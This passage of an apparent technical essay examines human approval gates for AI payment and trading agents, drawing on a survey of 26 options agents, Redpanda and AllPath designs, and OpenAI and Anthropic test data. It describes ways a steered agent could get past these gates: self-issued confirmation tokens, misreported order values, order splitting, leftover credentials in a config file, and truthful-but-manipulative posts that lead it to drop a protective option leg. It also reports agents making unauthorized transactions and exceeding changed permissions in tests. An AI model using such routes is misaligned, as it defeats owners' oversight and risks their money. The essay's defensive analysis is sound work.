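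If the payment changes after approval, the approval is void. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes an employee who approves an agent's order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The employee's identity check is still valid, but it doesn't show that the employee approves the revised order, so Tsipursky would require a new decision. If the change happens while the approver is still reading, the old prompt should disappear before the new one arrives.

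Circumstances can change while the payment instruction stays the same. An article on Habr, based partly on design materials from the company Whale CeFi, addresses this in crypto trades. Its proposed digest includes the state of the blockchain used to simulate the trade, the version of the firm's rules and an expiry time. If any of these changes, the system requests approval again. The author suggests testing such a system by resuming an old session with an outdated price, altering one byte after approval, shutting down the service that checks the rules and restarting the approval service halfway through a request. The article reports no results from these tests.

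### The cost of failing closed

When a legitimate request lapses, the firm might lose an early-payment discount, owe a late fee or miss a delivery. Suppose restarting a request costs €15 in staff time and a bad payment loses the whole €4,800. Failing open would then be cheaper if fewer than one in 320 unanswered requests were bad (15 / 4,800). An honest and fairly accurate agent might stay below that rate.

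The calculation fails when an attacker times bad requests for when nobody will answer, because a larger share of the unanswered requests are then bad. The loss could also exceed €4,800, because a fail-open system would pay the next unanswered request too. Average costs from normal operation are therefore a poor guide to the right default.

An attacker who can't steal from a fail-closed system can still block its payments, for example by overloading the approval service or getting a phone company to deactivate the approver's number. An extortionist could demand money to stop, and a rival could profit if a trader misses a payment needed to keep a position open. An agent steered by an attacker could also bury a genuine request under hundreds of trivial ones, although it could block payments more simply by never requesting approval.

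CIBA's errors don't reveal such an attack, because an expired request looks the same to the client whether the approver ignored the prompt, had a dead phone battery or never received it. Bangladesh Bank's staff faced the same ambiguity when they found the printer tray empty, and they assumed the harmless explanation. The approval service should therefore record whether each prompt reached the phone and alert somebody by another route when several don't arrive.

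The simplest way to avoid missed deadlines is to ask earlier. If an invoice is due in 30 days, the agent can request approval when the invoice arrives and give the approver several days to answer. A longer time limit also makes approvals harder to block. In a four-hour outage, every request with a one-hour limit sent during the first three hours will expire unanswered, but requests with a 24-hour limit can still be approved if the server resends the prompts afterwards. The authority to pay can still be short-lived if the system issues it only on the payment date, after checking that the invoice hasn't changed.

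The firm can also register a second channel, such as a hardware security key for an approver who loses their phone. The second channel has to be as strong as the first, because if staff accept approvals by email when the phone app is blocked, an attacker who can break into the mailbox has a reason to block the app. For a few payments that the firm must not miss, it may be better to approve a fixed payee and amount in advance. A separate accounting program should track due dates so that the firm notices an unpaid invoice even if the agent never reports it.

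### Redpanda's hidden threshold

Redpanda, a data infrastructure company, has demonstrated an approval step in a system that manages investment portfolios. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's three agents, which exchange messages only through channels that Redpanda's infrastructure controls. A Signal Agent researches the markets. A Decision Agent examines a client's portfolio and recommends a trade, with an estimated amount and a written reason. An Execution Agent sends orders to a broker.

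The infrastructure compares each order's estimated amount with a dollar threshold. Smaller orders go directly to the Execution Agent. Larger ones go to an Approval App, where a person approves or denies them. The system discards denied orders but keeps a record of them. The agents can't see or change the threshold. Each agent also has its own credentials for the message channels, and the Execution Agent's credentials don't let it approve an order, so the agents can't bypass human approval by writing an approval themselves.

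The main weakness is that the infrastructure compares a value estimated by the agent. Akidau and colleagues state that the Decision Agent can't avoid approval by misreporting an order's value, because the enforcement point comes after the agent. This is true only if the broker's order uses the dollar amount rather than the number of shares, and the paper doesn't specify which it uses. Suppose the agent recommends buying 10,000 shares and estimates their value at $900. An order for $900 would only make the trade smaller, but an order for 10,000 shares could let a large trade pass as a small one. The infrastructure could remove the doubt by calculating the value from the number of shares and a current market price.

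Hiding the threshold also offers limited protection against order splitting. The Decision Agent can inspect the client's positions, so a steered agent could learn roughly where the threshold lies by noticing which orders go through without delay. To catch splitting, the system would need to add up related orders, but the paper doesn't describe a rule for doing so. It also doesn't describe a check that the order sent to the broker matches the one the person approved. Such a check matters because the Execution Agent handles the order between those two steps, and Akidau and colleagues treat agents as untrusted in their threat model.

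They report no measurements of the demonstration and leave the delay and cost of their controls to future work. They also give no time limit for an order waiting in the Approval App. A time limit matters even more for a share order than for an invoice, because the €4,800 invoice amount stays fixed while the share price may move before the approver opens the app.

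## Approval steps in trading agents: 26 systems surveyed and one in use

Redpanda's demonstration sends large trades to a person, but most trading agents available today can trade without human involvement. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) surveyed AI systems for trading options. Of the 22 that can place orders, 17 can do so with no mandatory human step, and only three require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration.

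An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price (the strike) until a certain date. The seller receives a fee (the premium) and must honour the contract if the buyer uses it. Option orders are hard for an approver to check because a small change to an order can multiply the possible loss.

### How the survey chose and scored the systems

Wang and Saxena ran six searches on the code-sharing site GitHub, which returned 765 projects, and judged 215 of them to be genuine AI options agents. They also searched brokers' documentation and the research literature. From all this they scored 26 systems:

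- all 8 interfaces that brokers themselves offer to agents
- both academic systems they found
- all 7 open-source projects with at least 20 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity
- 9 less popular projects, which they picked to cover different designs

The survey checked each system for 18 safeguards, using only public papers, code and documentation. A safeguard got full marks if something outside the language model enforced it. It got partial marks if it was an instruction to the model, if it was optional, or if the agent could clear it.

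The survey scored each system's approval step by the most permissive configuration that the documents or code allow. The figure of 17 counts systems that can trade without a person, and some of their customers may well approve every order. Nine of the projects were hand-picked, so they can't show how common a design is. Without them, 13 of the 15 systems that can place orders need no human approval, so the result doesn't depend on including them.

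One person scored the first systems. A language model helped score the 13 that were added later, and a second AI-assisted pass rechecked the most important entries. The researchers report no measure of agreement between independent scorers. They also didn't attack any running system, and a broker may have safeguards that its documents leave out.

| What happens before an order goes out | Systems | Example |
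|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | The crypto exchange OKX's tool posts an option order straight to the exchange |
| A gate that the agent can clear, that is off by default, or that a setting removes | 7 | tastytrade's confirmation token |
| A person approves every order | 3 | Interactive Brokers' customers review and submit each draft |
| Fixed code selects the trade, and the model can only veto it | 2 | A hackathon entry that trades with simulated money |

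The last two systems don't require human approval either, but a steered model can't create an order in them. At worst, it can reject good trades.

Of the three systems that always include an approval step, Interactive Brokers' comes closest to this safeguard. The AI drafts an order, and the customer reviews and submits it in a separate tab on the broker's platform. A draft that nobody submits never becomes an order, so the system fails closed. The confirmation channel is independent only if the agent can't operate the customer's browser.

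Another of the three, a small project for the crypto options exchange Deribit, waits up to 30 seconds for a human response "before proceeding". Wang and Saxena don't specify whether an unanswered order then goes ahead, and none of their 18 safeguards covers what happens after a timeout. If the order does go ahead, the gate fails open and only two systems require approval.

### Gates that the agent can clear

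The seven systems in the second row have quite different weaknesses, although Wang and Saxena at one point call all seven gates agent-clearable.

| System | Gate | How an order gets past it without a person |
|---|---|---|
| tastytrade | A token from a trial run of the order | The agent requests the token and uses it |
| Trade It | A draft that needs a second command | The agent gives the second command |
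| trading_skills | A trial run by default | The agent changes one field to request a real order |
| Robinhood | A review before the trade | The customer or the agent can skip it |
| schwab-mcp | Approval through the messaging service Discord | The operator starts the software with a flag that removes the step |
| Agentic-Trader | Approval of each proposal | The default setting approves any order that passes the coded checks |
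| openalgo | No approval step on the route that agents use | The order goes directly to the broker |

The first three are agent-clearable in the strict sense, and so is Robinhood's on the survey's reading. But a steered agent can't remove the Discord approval unless it can restart the software, so an operator who never uses the flag may have a real safeguard. From its description, openalgo sounds more like a system with no gate. Counting it that way would make the split 11 and 6 but leave the total at 17.

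The broker tastytrade has the most carefully built of these gates. It offers software that connects an AI model to a customer's account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to use other programs. According to tastytrade's *MCP Server*, an order takes four steps:

1. The agent submits the order to a "dry run" tool, which checks it without placing it.
2. The software gives the agent a confirmation token. The token works once, lasts 60 seconds and contains a digest of the order and its destination.
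3. The agent submits the order again, with the token.
4. The software compares the order with the digest and sends it to the market if they match.

An agent therefore can't test an order for one share and then place one for a thousand. The token is tied to a specific transaction, expires quickly and is protected against reuse, all of which a good approval needs. But the agent completes all four steps itself, so no person approves the order.

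The gate can still help an honest agent catch a mistake. If the agent has entered the wrong quantity, the dry run shows how much of the account's buying power the order would use, and the agent may notice the error. A steered agent can read the same result and place the order anyway. It can also repeat the procedure any number of times, since every dry run produces a new token.

tastytrade's own documents disagree about whether a person has to confirm. In its announcement, tastytrade wrote that "the account owner must confirm every trade". But the disclosures that tastytrade published for the same product cover "automated or unattended trading" and make the customer responsible for it. The likely explanation is that the AI app on the customer's computer usually asks before it uses a tool. The announcement explains that customers can approve a tool once or allow it from then on, though it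 adds that placing or changing an order needs a separate confirmation. The token meets that description even when the agent supplies it. Any question from the AI app would be an in-band confirmation, and an automated system that the customer built might not ask one.

*Agent Quickstart*, tastytrade's page for AI agents, tells them to get "explicit human approval" before trading with real money, but this is only an instruction to the model. The same page shows how to send an order directly to the broker's servers without a token. The software runs on the customer's own computer, and its setup puts the account credentials in a configuration file there. An agent that can read that file and send web requests could bypass the gate completely, which is the spare-credential problem from the first section.

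The crypto exchange Kraken has a simpler gate. Its software for agents marks orders, withdrawals and transfers as dangerous, and refuses them unless the request includes a field called "acknowledged" with the value "true". The agent fills in that field itself, so it can pass the gate on its own judgment, although Kraken describes this as a confirmation gate that works "without relying on the agent's judgment alone". An option set when the software starts removes this step.

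Robinhood, a broker with about 27 million funded customers, shows why the default setting matters. When it opened its platform to agents in May 2026, it promised that agents would preview trades "when appropriate" and let customers opt in to manual approval of credit card purchases (Robinhood, 2026). A later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes approval of each trade as on by default, though Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent may still trade without the customer's direct input on each transaction. So a customer who never opened the settings would have had to approve trades under the later default, but not card purchases under the launch terms.

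Robinhood also gives the agent a separate account, which the customer has to fund. This limits the agent to the money in that account even if the approval step fails. This limit is probably more dependable than an approval setting that customers can turn off when they tire of the prompts.

### Dropping one line from an order

Suppose an agent plans to sell a put option on a share that trades a little above $100. A put gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, called the strike, so whoever sells the put loses money if the share price falls far enough. To limit that loss, the agent also buys a put with a lower strike. Traders call this combination a bull put spread and each option in it a leg.

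In the example from Wang and Saxena, the agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95. After paying for the second put, it keeps $1.00 per share. One contract covers 100 shares, so the account receives $100.

If the share price falls below $95, the second put gains as much as the first one loses, and the loss stops growing:

maximum loss = (100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400

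If the agent leaves out the second put, nothing limits the loss until the share price reaches zero:

maximum loss = (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900

That is about 25 times as much, although the agent still has the same opinion about where the share price is going. The difference doesn't show up in ordinary conditions:

| Share price when the options expire | Result with both puts | Result without the protective put |
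|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $90 | −$400 | −$900 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The example keeps the payment at $1.00 per share in both cases to make them easy to compare. In practice, an agent that didn't buy the second put would receive more. If that put cost $0.50 per share, the account would receive $150 instead of $100, and the maximum loss would be $9,850. The more dangerous order looks slightly better on a screen that shows only the money coming in.

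An attacker can bring this about without lying. A post could truthfully say that the protective put expires worthless most of the time and argue that it is therefore a waste of money. A filter that looks for false claims or hidden commands would miss this post. If the agent accepts the argument, it drops the put and honestly reports that it has improved the expected return.

An approver could easily miss the change because the order names a familiar company, goes in the expected direction and brings in a premium, like the orders before it. Wang and Saxena point out that two products, from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, require the customer to approve every order but can still expose the customer to unlimited loss. Selling a call option can do this because the seller has to deliver shares at the strike price however high the market price goes. Human approval doesn't cap the loss from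 an approved order, though it does limit how often such an agent can trade.

The rules that trigger approval can also fail to cover the order. A rule that requires approval for payments over $1,000 doesn't apply when the account receives $150. The main coded limit in tastytrade's software caps the buying power one order may use, at $50,000 by default. Even if the broker reserved the full $9,900 for each contract, the agent could sell five unprotected puts, because they would use $49,500 of buying power, which is below the cap.

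### What the approver would need to see

Wang and Saxena recommend a confirmation that is sent through a channel the agent doesn't control, applies only to a digest of the exact order, and shows the broker's calculation of the maximum loss. The first two features provide the independence and transaction binding that payments need. The third adapts the approval card to trading, where the amount that changes hands on the day is a poor measure of the risk.

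The broker should calculate the figure because a steered agent could make one up. The broker has the order and the account's other holdings, and for a simple spread the calculation is the subtraction above. An approver who usually sees "Maximum loss: $400" would have a good chance of noticing "Maximum loss: $9,900". For an unprotected call, the card would have to show "No maximum".

Only 4 of the 22 surveyed systems that can place orders calculate a trade's maximum loss and enforce a limit on it beforehand. Ten enforce some limit outside the model, but the survey counts mandatory human approval as a limit, and most of the other limits restrict order size, which is little help if each contract can lose 25 times the expected amount.

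The researchers also want brokers to reject orders automatically if the possible loss is unlimited or exceeds the account's cap. They would apply this test to the whole order and to each leg, because one leg might go through without the other. Taken literally, this test would block many ordinary spreads, since the $100 put could lose $9,900 by itself. A more practical rule would require both legs to execute together or not at all. One of the hackathon projects already submits its spreads as single orders for this reason.

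Another recommendation is to ban agents from selling unprotected options, as Robinhood and the broker Alpaca already do. This removes unlimited losses but doesn't prevent the loss in the example. Both brokers let an account sell a put without a protective leg if it holds enough cash to buy the shares, here $10,000. If the agent drops the protective leg in such an account, the order is still allowed and the maximum loss is still $9,900, so the customer needs the loss figure even at a broker with a ban.

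Showing the maximum loss wouldn't expose every manipulated trade. Option prices rise when traders expect large price swings, for example before an earnings report, and usually fall once the news is out. In another of the survey's examples, an agent buys a 30-day call option before such an event. The option's price assumes yearly swings of 80%, and that assumption drops to 25% after the event. The trade then makes money only if the share price rises by more than 8.7%. An attacker who exaggerated the coming news could get the agent to overpay. The approver would see a correct maximum loss, equal to the price of the option, and a prediction that might well come true.

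To judge that trade, the approver would need to know whether the option was expensive, and few people can tell that from a price chart. None of the 26 systems checks market data against an independent source, so the agent's explanation may rest on a wrong number that neither the agent nor the approver can detect. A cap on the premium would at least limit the loss.

The survey found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent, and many of these systems are very new. Of the 215 eligible GitHub projects, 129 appeared in the two weeks around one hackathon in August and September 2026. The example of the order without its protective leg is therefore a calculation of what could happen in an attack.

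### AllPath's approval queue

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that has had to wait for human approval in practice. AllPath has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which trades at real market prices with simulated money. A second account mirrors the operator's real investments but never sends orders, so the operator has to place any approved trade by hand.

Each of AllPath's strategies is a file containing a reason for the investment and rules such as "buy if the price falls below $155". Ordinary code, not a language model, checks these rules against market prices. When a rule's condition is met, the system can notify the operator, put an order in an approval queue or trade immediately, depending on the strategy's settings. Each night, a language model reviews the day's events and can propose changes to the rules.

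When an order needs approval, the operator can answer on a web page or through a link in a notification. Each link works for one decision, expires after 24 hours and stops working after its first use, even if the trade then fails. The system stores only a digest of the link's secret code, so someone who copied the database couldn't reconstruct a working link.

The approval page updates whenever the operator opens it. In Zhang's demonstration data, a rule proposes buying $2,000 of shares in the chip maker AMD because the price has dropped to $154.62. By the time the operator looks, the price is $164.15. The page shows both prices and the 6.2% difference, so the operator can see that the reason for buying no longer applies. It also shows the estimated number of shares and whether the market is open.

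For changes to a strategy, the code itself rejects outdated drafts. Suppose a strategy sells its shares if the price falls below $140, and the agent drafts two changes to that file. The first adds a purchase rule, and the second raises the threshold to $150. The operator approves the second. Without this check, later approving the first draft would unintentionally restore the $140 threshold, which that draft still contains.

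A reviewer found this fault before it reached the running system. AllPath now applies a change only if the current file is byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent started from. When the operator's chat agent drafts a newer change to the same strategy, the system also cancels that agent's older draft and its approval link. This happened to three drafts on 8 September.

Zhang describes no such check for share orders. If the AMD price has risen past the rule's limit, the card shows the change but the operator can still approve the order. The agent wrote in a note to itself that approvals took roughly 20 to 120 minutes and that the prices of volatile shares moved in the meantime. A sale meant for above $1,050 went through at $1,038, and a purchase meant for below $1,030 went through at $1,034. The agent concluded that it should treat its trigger prices as approximate. A stricter system would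 include the price limit in the order, so that approval couldn't produce a trade outside it.

### What expires, and what the agent can reach

The 24-hour limit applies only to the link. One of the agent's requests waited 80.7 hours for a decision. Any link sent with it would have expired by then, so the operator must still have been able to answer on the web page. Zhang describes no time limit for the requests themselves. In the previous section's terms, AllPath fails closed by holding requests instead of cancelling them.

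According to *Trade Approvals*, the manual of a small open-source trading project, the project's pending orders also never expire, and the software may generate duplicates if nobody acts on them. The manual suggests that users adopt a personal rule, such as rejecting any order older than four hours, though the software could enforce such a rule itself.

AllPath's agent has no tool for approving anything, including its own proposals, so it can't clear the approval step itself, as an agent using tastytrade can. It also can't change the spending limits, decide which strategies are active or give itself permission to trade without approval. Zhang calls the component that displays requests and records the answers a "review agent", but lists no language model for it. That matters because a model there might record an approval that the operator never gave.

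The channel is only partly independent, however. The operator can talk to the agent on Telegram, the same messaging app that delivers notifications with approval links. A steered agent could send a reassuring message just before a genuine request, or imitate a notification. Neither would give it a valid link, but either could influence the operator's decision to click one. A separate app for approvals would remove this problem. The whole system also runs on one consumer computer, so malware there could probably reach both the agent and the approval queue.

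### Twelve orders and six proposals

The operator approved 11 of the 12 share orders that went through the queue between August and the end of September. This doesn't necessarily mean the approval step is unneeded, though *Trade Approvals* advises users who approve more than 90% of orders to consider giving the software more freedom.

AllPath's approval rate of 92% would barely qualify, but one more refusal would have lowered it to 83%. A high rate can also come from an inattentive approver rather than a good agent. The next section has better evidence on how carefully people check. And an attacker can wait until a run of harmless orders has led the owner to remove the gate.

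The operator was more critical of changes to the strategies. From 11 to 27 August, every change that the agent proposed in its nightly review needed approval. The operator accepted four of the six proposals and rejected two. The median response time was 8.8 hours, and times ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours. The longest delay included a weekend.

These times mostly reflect when the agent asked. It made its proposals after the market closed, and the operator often answered the next morning. A one-hour limit would have cancelled at least three of the six. A night's delay does little harm when the proposal is a change to a long-term strategy, but it would make an approval useless for many trades.

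One of the accepted proposals fixed a safety limit. The strategy was supposed to stop buying once Nvidia shares reached 12% of the portfolio, but someone had written the limit as 12 when the system expected the decimal 0.12. Since a share's weight in the portfolio would normally never exceed 1, the limit would never have stopped a purchase. The file had passed the system's checks, and the agent found the error when it reviewed the strategy.

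Both rejected proposals came after prices had risen well above the levels at which the strategies planned to buy. The agent suggested buying closer to the current price. The proposals broke no rule, so no coded check could have blocked them. The operator refused them, believing that chip shares move in cycles and would become cheaper again.

The vetoes show that a person can contribute a judgement that fixed rules don't contain, but not that the judgement was right. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, and the operator recorded the reason for the vetoes on 12 September, about two weeks after the second veto.

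From the evening of 27 August, the agent's nightly changes took effect without approval if they passed the coded checks. The system applied 56 of them over five weeks, each within about two minutes, and the checks rejected none. Changes that the agent drafted in conversation with the operator still needed approval, and the operator accepted 53 of the 54 that reached a decision. That high rate would be expected if the operator had asked for many of the changes.

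The agent added 19 rules without approval in those five weeks. The operator removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night, so the removals represent at most eight separate decisions. The operator may also have removed some rules for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Even without the approval step, the operator still had to review the changes, but only after the rules were already active. The operator can delete an unwanted rule from a strategy file, but any trades the rule made in those eight days remain. A payment to a stranger may be impossible to reverse.

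All of this comes from one operator, the paper's first author, over seven and a half weeks. An author studying human approval has an unusual reason to take it seriously. The use of simulated money could have had the opposite effect, since a careless approval couldn't lose real money. Market conditions also changed between the two periods, so the figures can't show which arrangement was safer.

### When doing nothing is the risky choice

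AllPath's code limits the value of each order, except orders that close an option position. Zhang explains that closing a position reduces risk, and that a limit that prevented the operator from exiting a losing position would itself be dangerous.

The exception concerns a coded limit, because AllPath's option trades never wait for a person, but the same reasoning applies to an approval step that fails closed. If nobody approves the €4,800 invoice, the firm keeps its money, but if nobody approves the sale of a falling share, the owner is still exposed to further losses. Suppose someone bought 100 shares at $100 and wants to sell if the price drops below $90. If the request arrives at night and the price is $80 by morning, the loss grows from about $1,000 to $2,000 while the sale waits for approval.

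AllPath was once unable to fully exit a position because a program it used for option trades was unavailable for two and a half hours. The system had already sold the shares, but it failed 18 times to close the accompanying options before an attempt worked. An approver who was asleep would have had the same effect as the outage.

One solution is to get the approval in advance. AllPath can sell shares automatically under a rule that the strategy marks as needing no further approval, and only the operator can activate a strategy. The operator therefore has time to decide on the selling price before an emergency. This works only if the approval takes effect. At one point, all four of AllPath's live strategies spent days in draft status, in which the system doesn't watch prices or trade. None of their protective sales would have happened, but every screen looked normal. The operator eventually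 noticed, and the system now labels such strategies "not monitored".

An exemption for risk-reducing trades also needs a careful definition. In the spread example, selling the protective $95 put closes an option position but raises the maximum loss from about $400 to about $9,900. A steered agent could exploit a rule that exempts every closing trade. Cancelling orders raises the same problem. tastytrade's software requires no token to cancel an order, which makes sense for an unwanted purchase, but cancelling an order to sell a share if its price falls removes the owner's protection.

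The enforcement point should therefore ignore the agent's label and calculate the maximum loss of the whole position before and after the trade. If the maximum loss would be no higher afterwards, the trade can go ahead without approval. The trade should also have a price limit, because an attacker could profit by getting the agent to offer a thinly traded option far below its value and then buying it.

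AllPath keeps one limit on closing trades, a maximum number of trades per day. That limit could still stop the operator from closing a position on a busy day, or after a steered agent had used up the allowance on trivial orders. Reserving part of the allowance for trades that reduce the maximum loss would prevent this.

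## How reliably agents ask and people check

AllPath's operator approved nearly every share order, but that doesn't show how many bad orders the operator would have caught. An approval step stops a bad payment only if the agent asks the approver about it and the approver refuses. The catch rate is the percentage of bad requests that approvers refuse. If an agent asks about 98% of its bad payments and the catch rate is 40%, the approval step stops about 39% of them (0.98 × 0.40).

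### How often agents ask

Many products let the language model decide when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI has published test results for this since January 2025, when it released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on customers' behalf.

According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator made 13 mistakes on 100 everyday tasks when it had no safeguards. Five of them were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as sending an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask before actions such as completing a purchase. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have.

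OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is very close to the rate at which Operator asked for confirmation, so OpenAI probably counted a mistake as prevented whenever Operator asked about it. If users noticed only 40% of the mistakes they were asked about, the reduction would be about 37%.

Later test results list payments separately. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's Operator card, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

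| System | Date | Asked before risky actions in general | Asked before financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | Not reported separately |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | 93–94% | 98–100% |

OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. In testing, ChatGPT agent always asked before making purchases, but it refused only 89% of the financial tasks it was supposed to refuse outright, including transfers between accounts.

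The newest figures come from a harder test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, and made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated. Every task still had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions that tell the model when it must stop and get the user's approval.

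| Model | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorized transactions by the three older models. It had less effect on Astra, which made few even without it. OpenAI built the tasks to provoke failures, so these rates are less alarming than they would be in ordinary use.

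GPT-5.6 Sol asked before 98% of financial transactions in the July test, but 7.4% of the results in the harder test were unauthorized transactions, even with the policy. The two tests measure different things, since an agent can ask before nearly every straightforward purchase and still misunderstand what it may buy when the instructions are confusing.

Longer jobs can also make agents less reliable. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents based on Astra that work continuously and contact their owners by email, text message and Slack. In one test, a dot worked through a series of tasks while its permissions changed, often without anyone telling it. The dot went moderately beyond its permitted scope in 8.6% of runs when five tasks separated the first from the last, and in 19.7% when ten did. None of the violations was severe, but an agent that loses track of its permissions may also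 fail to ask when it should.

Dots did better against prompt injection. OpenAI sent them 16,600 malicious emails, which another AI system had written to make dots divert payments, disclose private information or forward mail, and none succeeded. An attacker could still find a method that the other system didn't. People who tried to manipulate dots by hand found weaknesses in how the dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy, which fixed the problem in the scenarios it retested.

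Asking too often is also a mistake. An agent could score 100% on all these tests by asking about everything, including payments its owner has already approved, so OpenAI also measures how often its GPT-5.4 Thinking model requests unnecessary confirmations.

A fixed rule at the enforcement point prevents errors that come from letting the agent decide when to ask, because the system holds any payment above the threshold whether or not the agent thinks confirmation is necessary. This matters most when an attacker has told the agent not to ask, because its average rate of asking on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how often it will ask under attack.

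### Bank customers and the wrong account number

Even if the system asks every time, the approver has to notice when something is wrong. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied this with online banking in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008). For each payment, the bank sent a one-time password and the recipient's account number to the customer's phone. The customer had to copy the password to confirm the payment.

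Some customers didn't notice when the account number in the text message wasn't the one they meant to pay. AlZomai concluded that about one in five transactions was vulnerable even to an obvious attack. He blamed human error and the usability of the text-message system more than any technical fault, according to Innovations Report's *Human error puts online banking security at risk*.

In this case, the phone showed the true account number and the customer had the information needed to refuse. This failure differs from the one at Bybit, where the screen showed false information, and from scams in which the payer believes the account belongs to their bank.

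A success rate of one in five for obvious changes implies that people catch about 80% of them. Subtler changes are probably harder to catch. A person who compares only the last four digits will miss a change in the middle, and a crypto thief can generate addresses until one has the same first and last characters as the one the owner expects.

Software is much better than people at comparing long numbers. A payment system can check the account against the firm's supplier list and show the approver "First payment to this account" if the account isn't listed. The approver can then focus on what software can't easily judge, such as whether the supplier really changed banks.

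### A dangerous command among routine ones

A much larger and newer experiment involved Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, the agent asks the developer for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in an environment built for the study.

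Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Approving the request did no damage, because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen.

143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

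The sample is large enough that chance can't explain such a low rate, but there are other reasons for caution. Anthropic published the study to support a product that replaces most human approvals with automated ones, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. They approved coding actions, not payments, and did so in-band. Payment approvers might do considerably better, because "Pay €4,800 to this supplier" is easier to understand than a line of code.

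The decline during a session is also hard to interpret. Testers may have become careless after dozens of harmless requests, but those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomize when each tester saw the dangerous command, then compare testers who had worked at a similar speed.

### How approval habits change

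According to the same article, Anthropic found that real users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

If one payment in 500 is bad, a perfect approver approves 99.8% of payments, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence of fatigue is that many users try to avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

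An Anthropic study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to let Claude Code run without any manual approval. According to notes on the study by the website jc-aiwiki, auto-approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. This suggests that they were still supervising it. They approved fewer actions in advance and instead watched the work, stepping in when something went wrong.

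That can be a sensible way to supervise programming, because a developer can often restore an earlier version of a file. It works badly for payments, because an owner who interrupts an agent a minute after a transfer may be too late to get the money back. The figures show how people come to treat approval requests, but a firm shouldn't supervise payments the same way.

### Repeated prompts and number matching

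Number matching is a common form of the secret transfer that NIST requires to protect against repeated login prompts. The login screen shows a number, and the account owner has to type it into the phone.

Requiring the owner to type a number shown on the login screen makes it much harder to approve a request by reflex. An owner who isn't logging in doesn't see the number, so an attacker would have to contact them and persuade them to enter it.

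With an unattended agent, the approver might never see the number. The agent could pass it on in a message, but a steered agent could also do this and add a convincing explanation. The approver can also type the number without looking at the payee. In a study by AlZomai and colleagues, customers had to copy a password by hand, and some still missed the wrong account number next to it.

A better version for payments would ask the approver to type a key payment detail, such as the last four digits of the supplier's account, copied from the firm's own records. The system would refuse the payment if the detail didn't match the instruction. This takes longer than tapping a button, so it makes most sense for large payments and new payees.

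### The price of one stopped payment

All this checking takes time. Suppose that one payment in 500 is bad, each check takes 20 seconds and the approver catches 40% of the bad ones. On average, 2.5 bad payments have to come up before the approver stops one, which means 1,250 checks:

1,250 × 20 seconds = 25,000 seconds, or about 6.9 hours

The result depends heavily on the catch rate. The next table uses the catch rates from the two experiments and keeps the other assumptions the same. It is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's testers weren't checking payments.

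| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Attention needed to stop one bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | AlZomai and colleagues, obvious attacks (approximate) | 3.5 hours |
| 40% | Illustration | 6.9 hours |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, overall | 20.4 hours |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 55.6 hours |

The catch rate also changes the first section's estimate of how many bad requests get through. That estimate was based on approvers wrongly approving 10% of the bad requests sent to them and leaving 30% unanswered. If they instead catch only 40% of the bad requests they answer, they wrongly approve 42% of all those sent to them (0.70 × 0.60). The share that gets through a fail-closed system rises from 14.5% to about 45%. A fail-open system would let through about 73%, so failing closed still helps, but many bad requests get through either way when checking is poor.

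A firm can measure its own catch rate by occasionally putting a fake bad payment in the queue, as Anthropic's researchers did with commands. The enforcement point has to recognize the fake and never release it. With 50 fakes and a true catch rate of 40%, the measured rate would usually fall between 26% and 54%. This rough estimate would still distinguish a fairly careful approver from one who approves everything.

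### Asking only about larger payments

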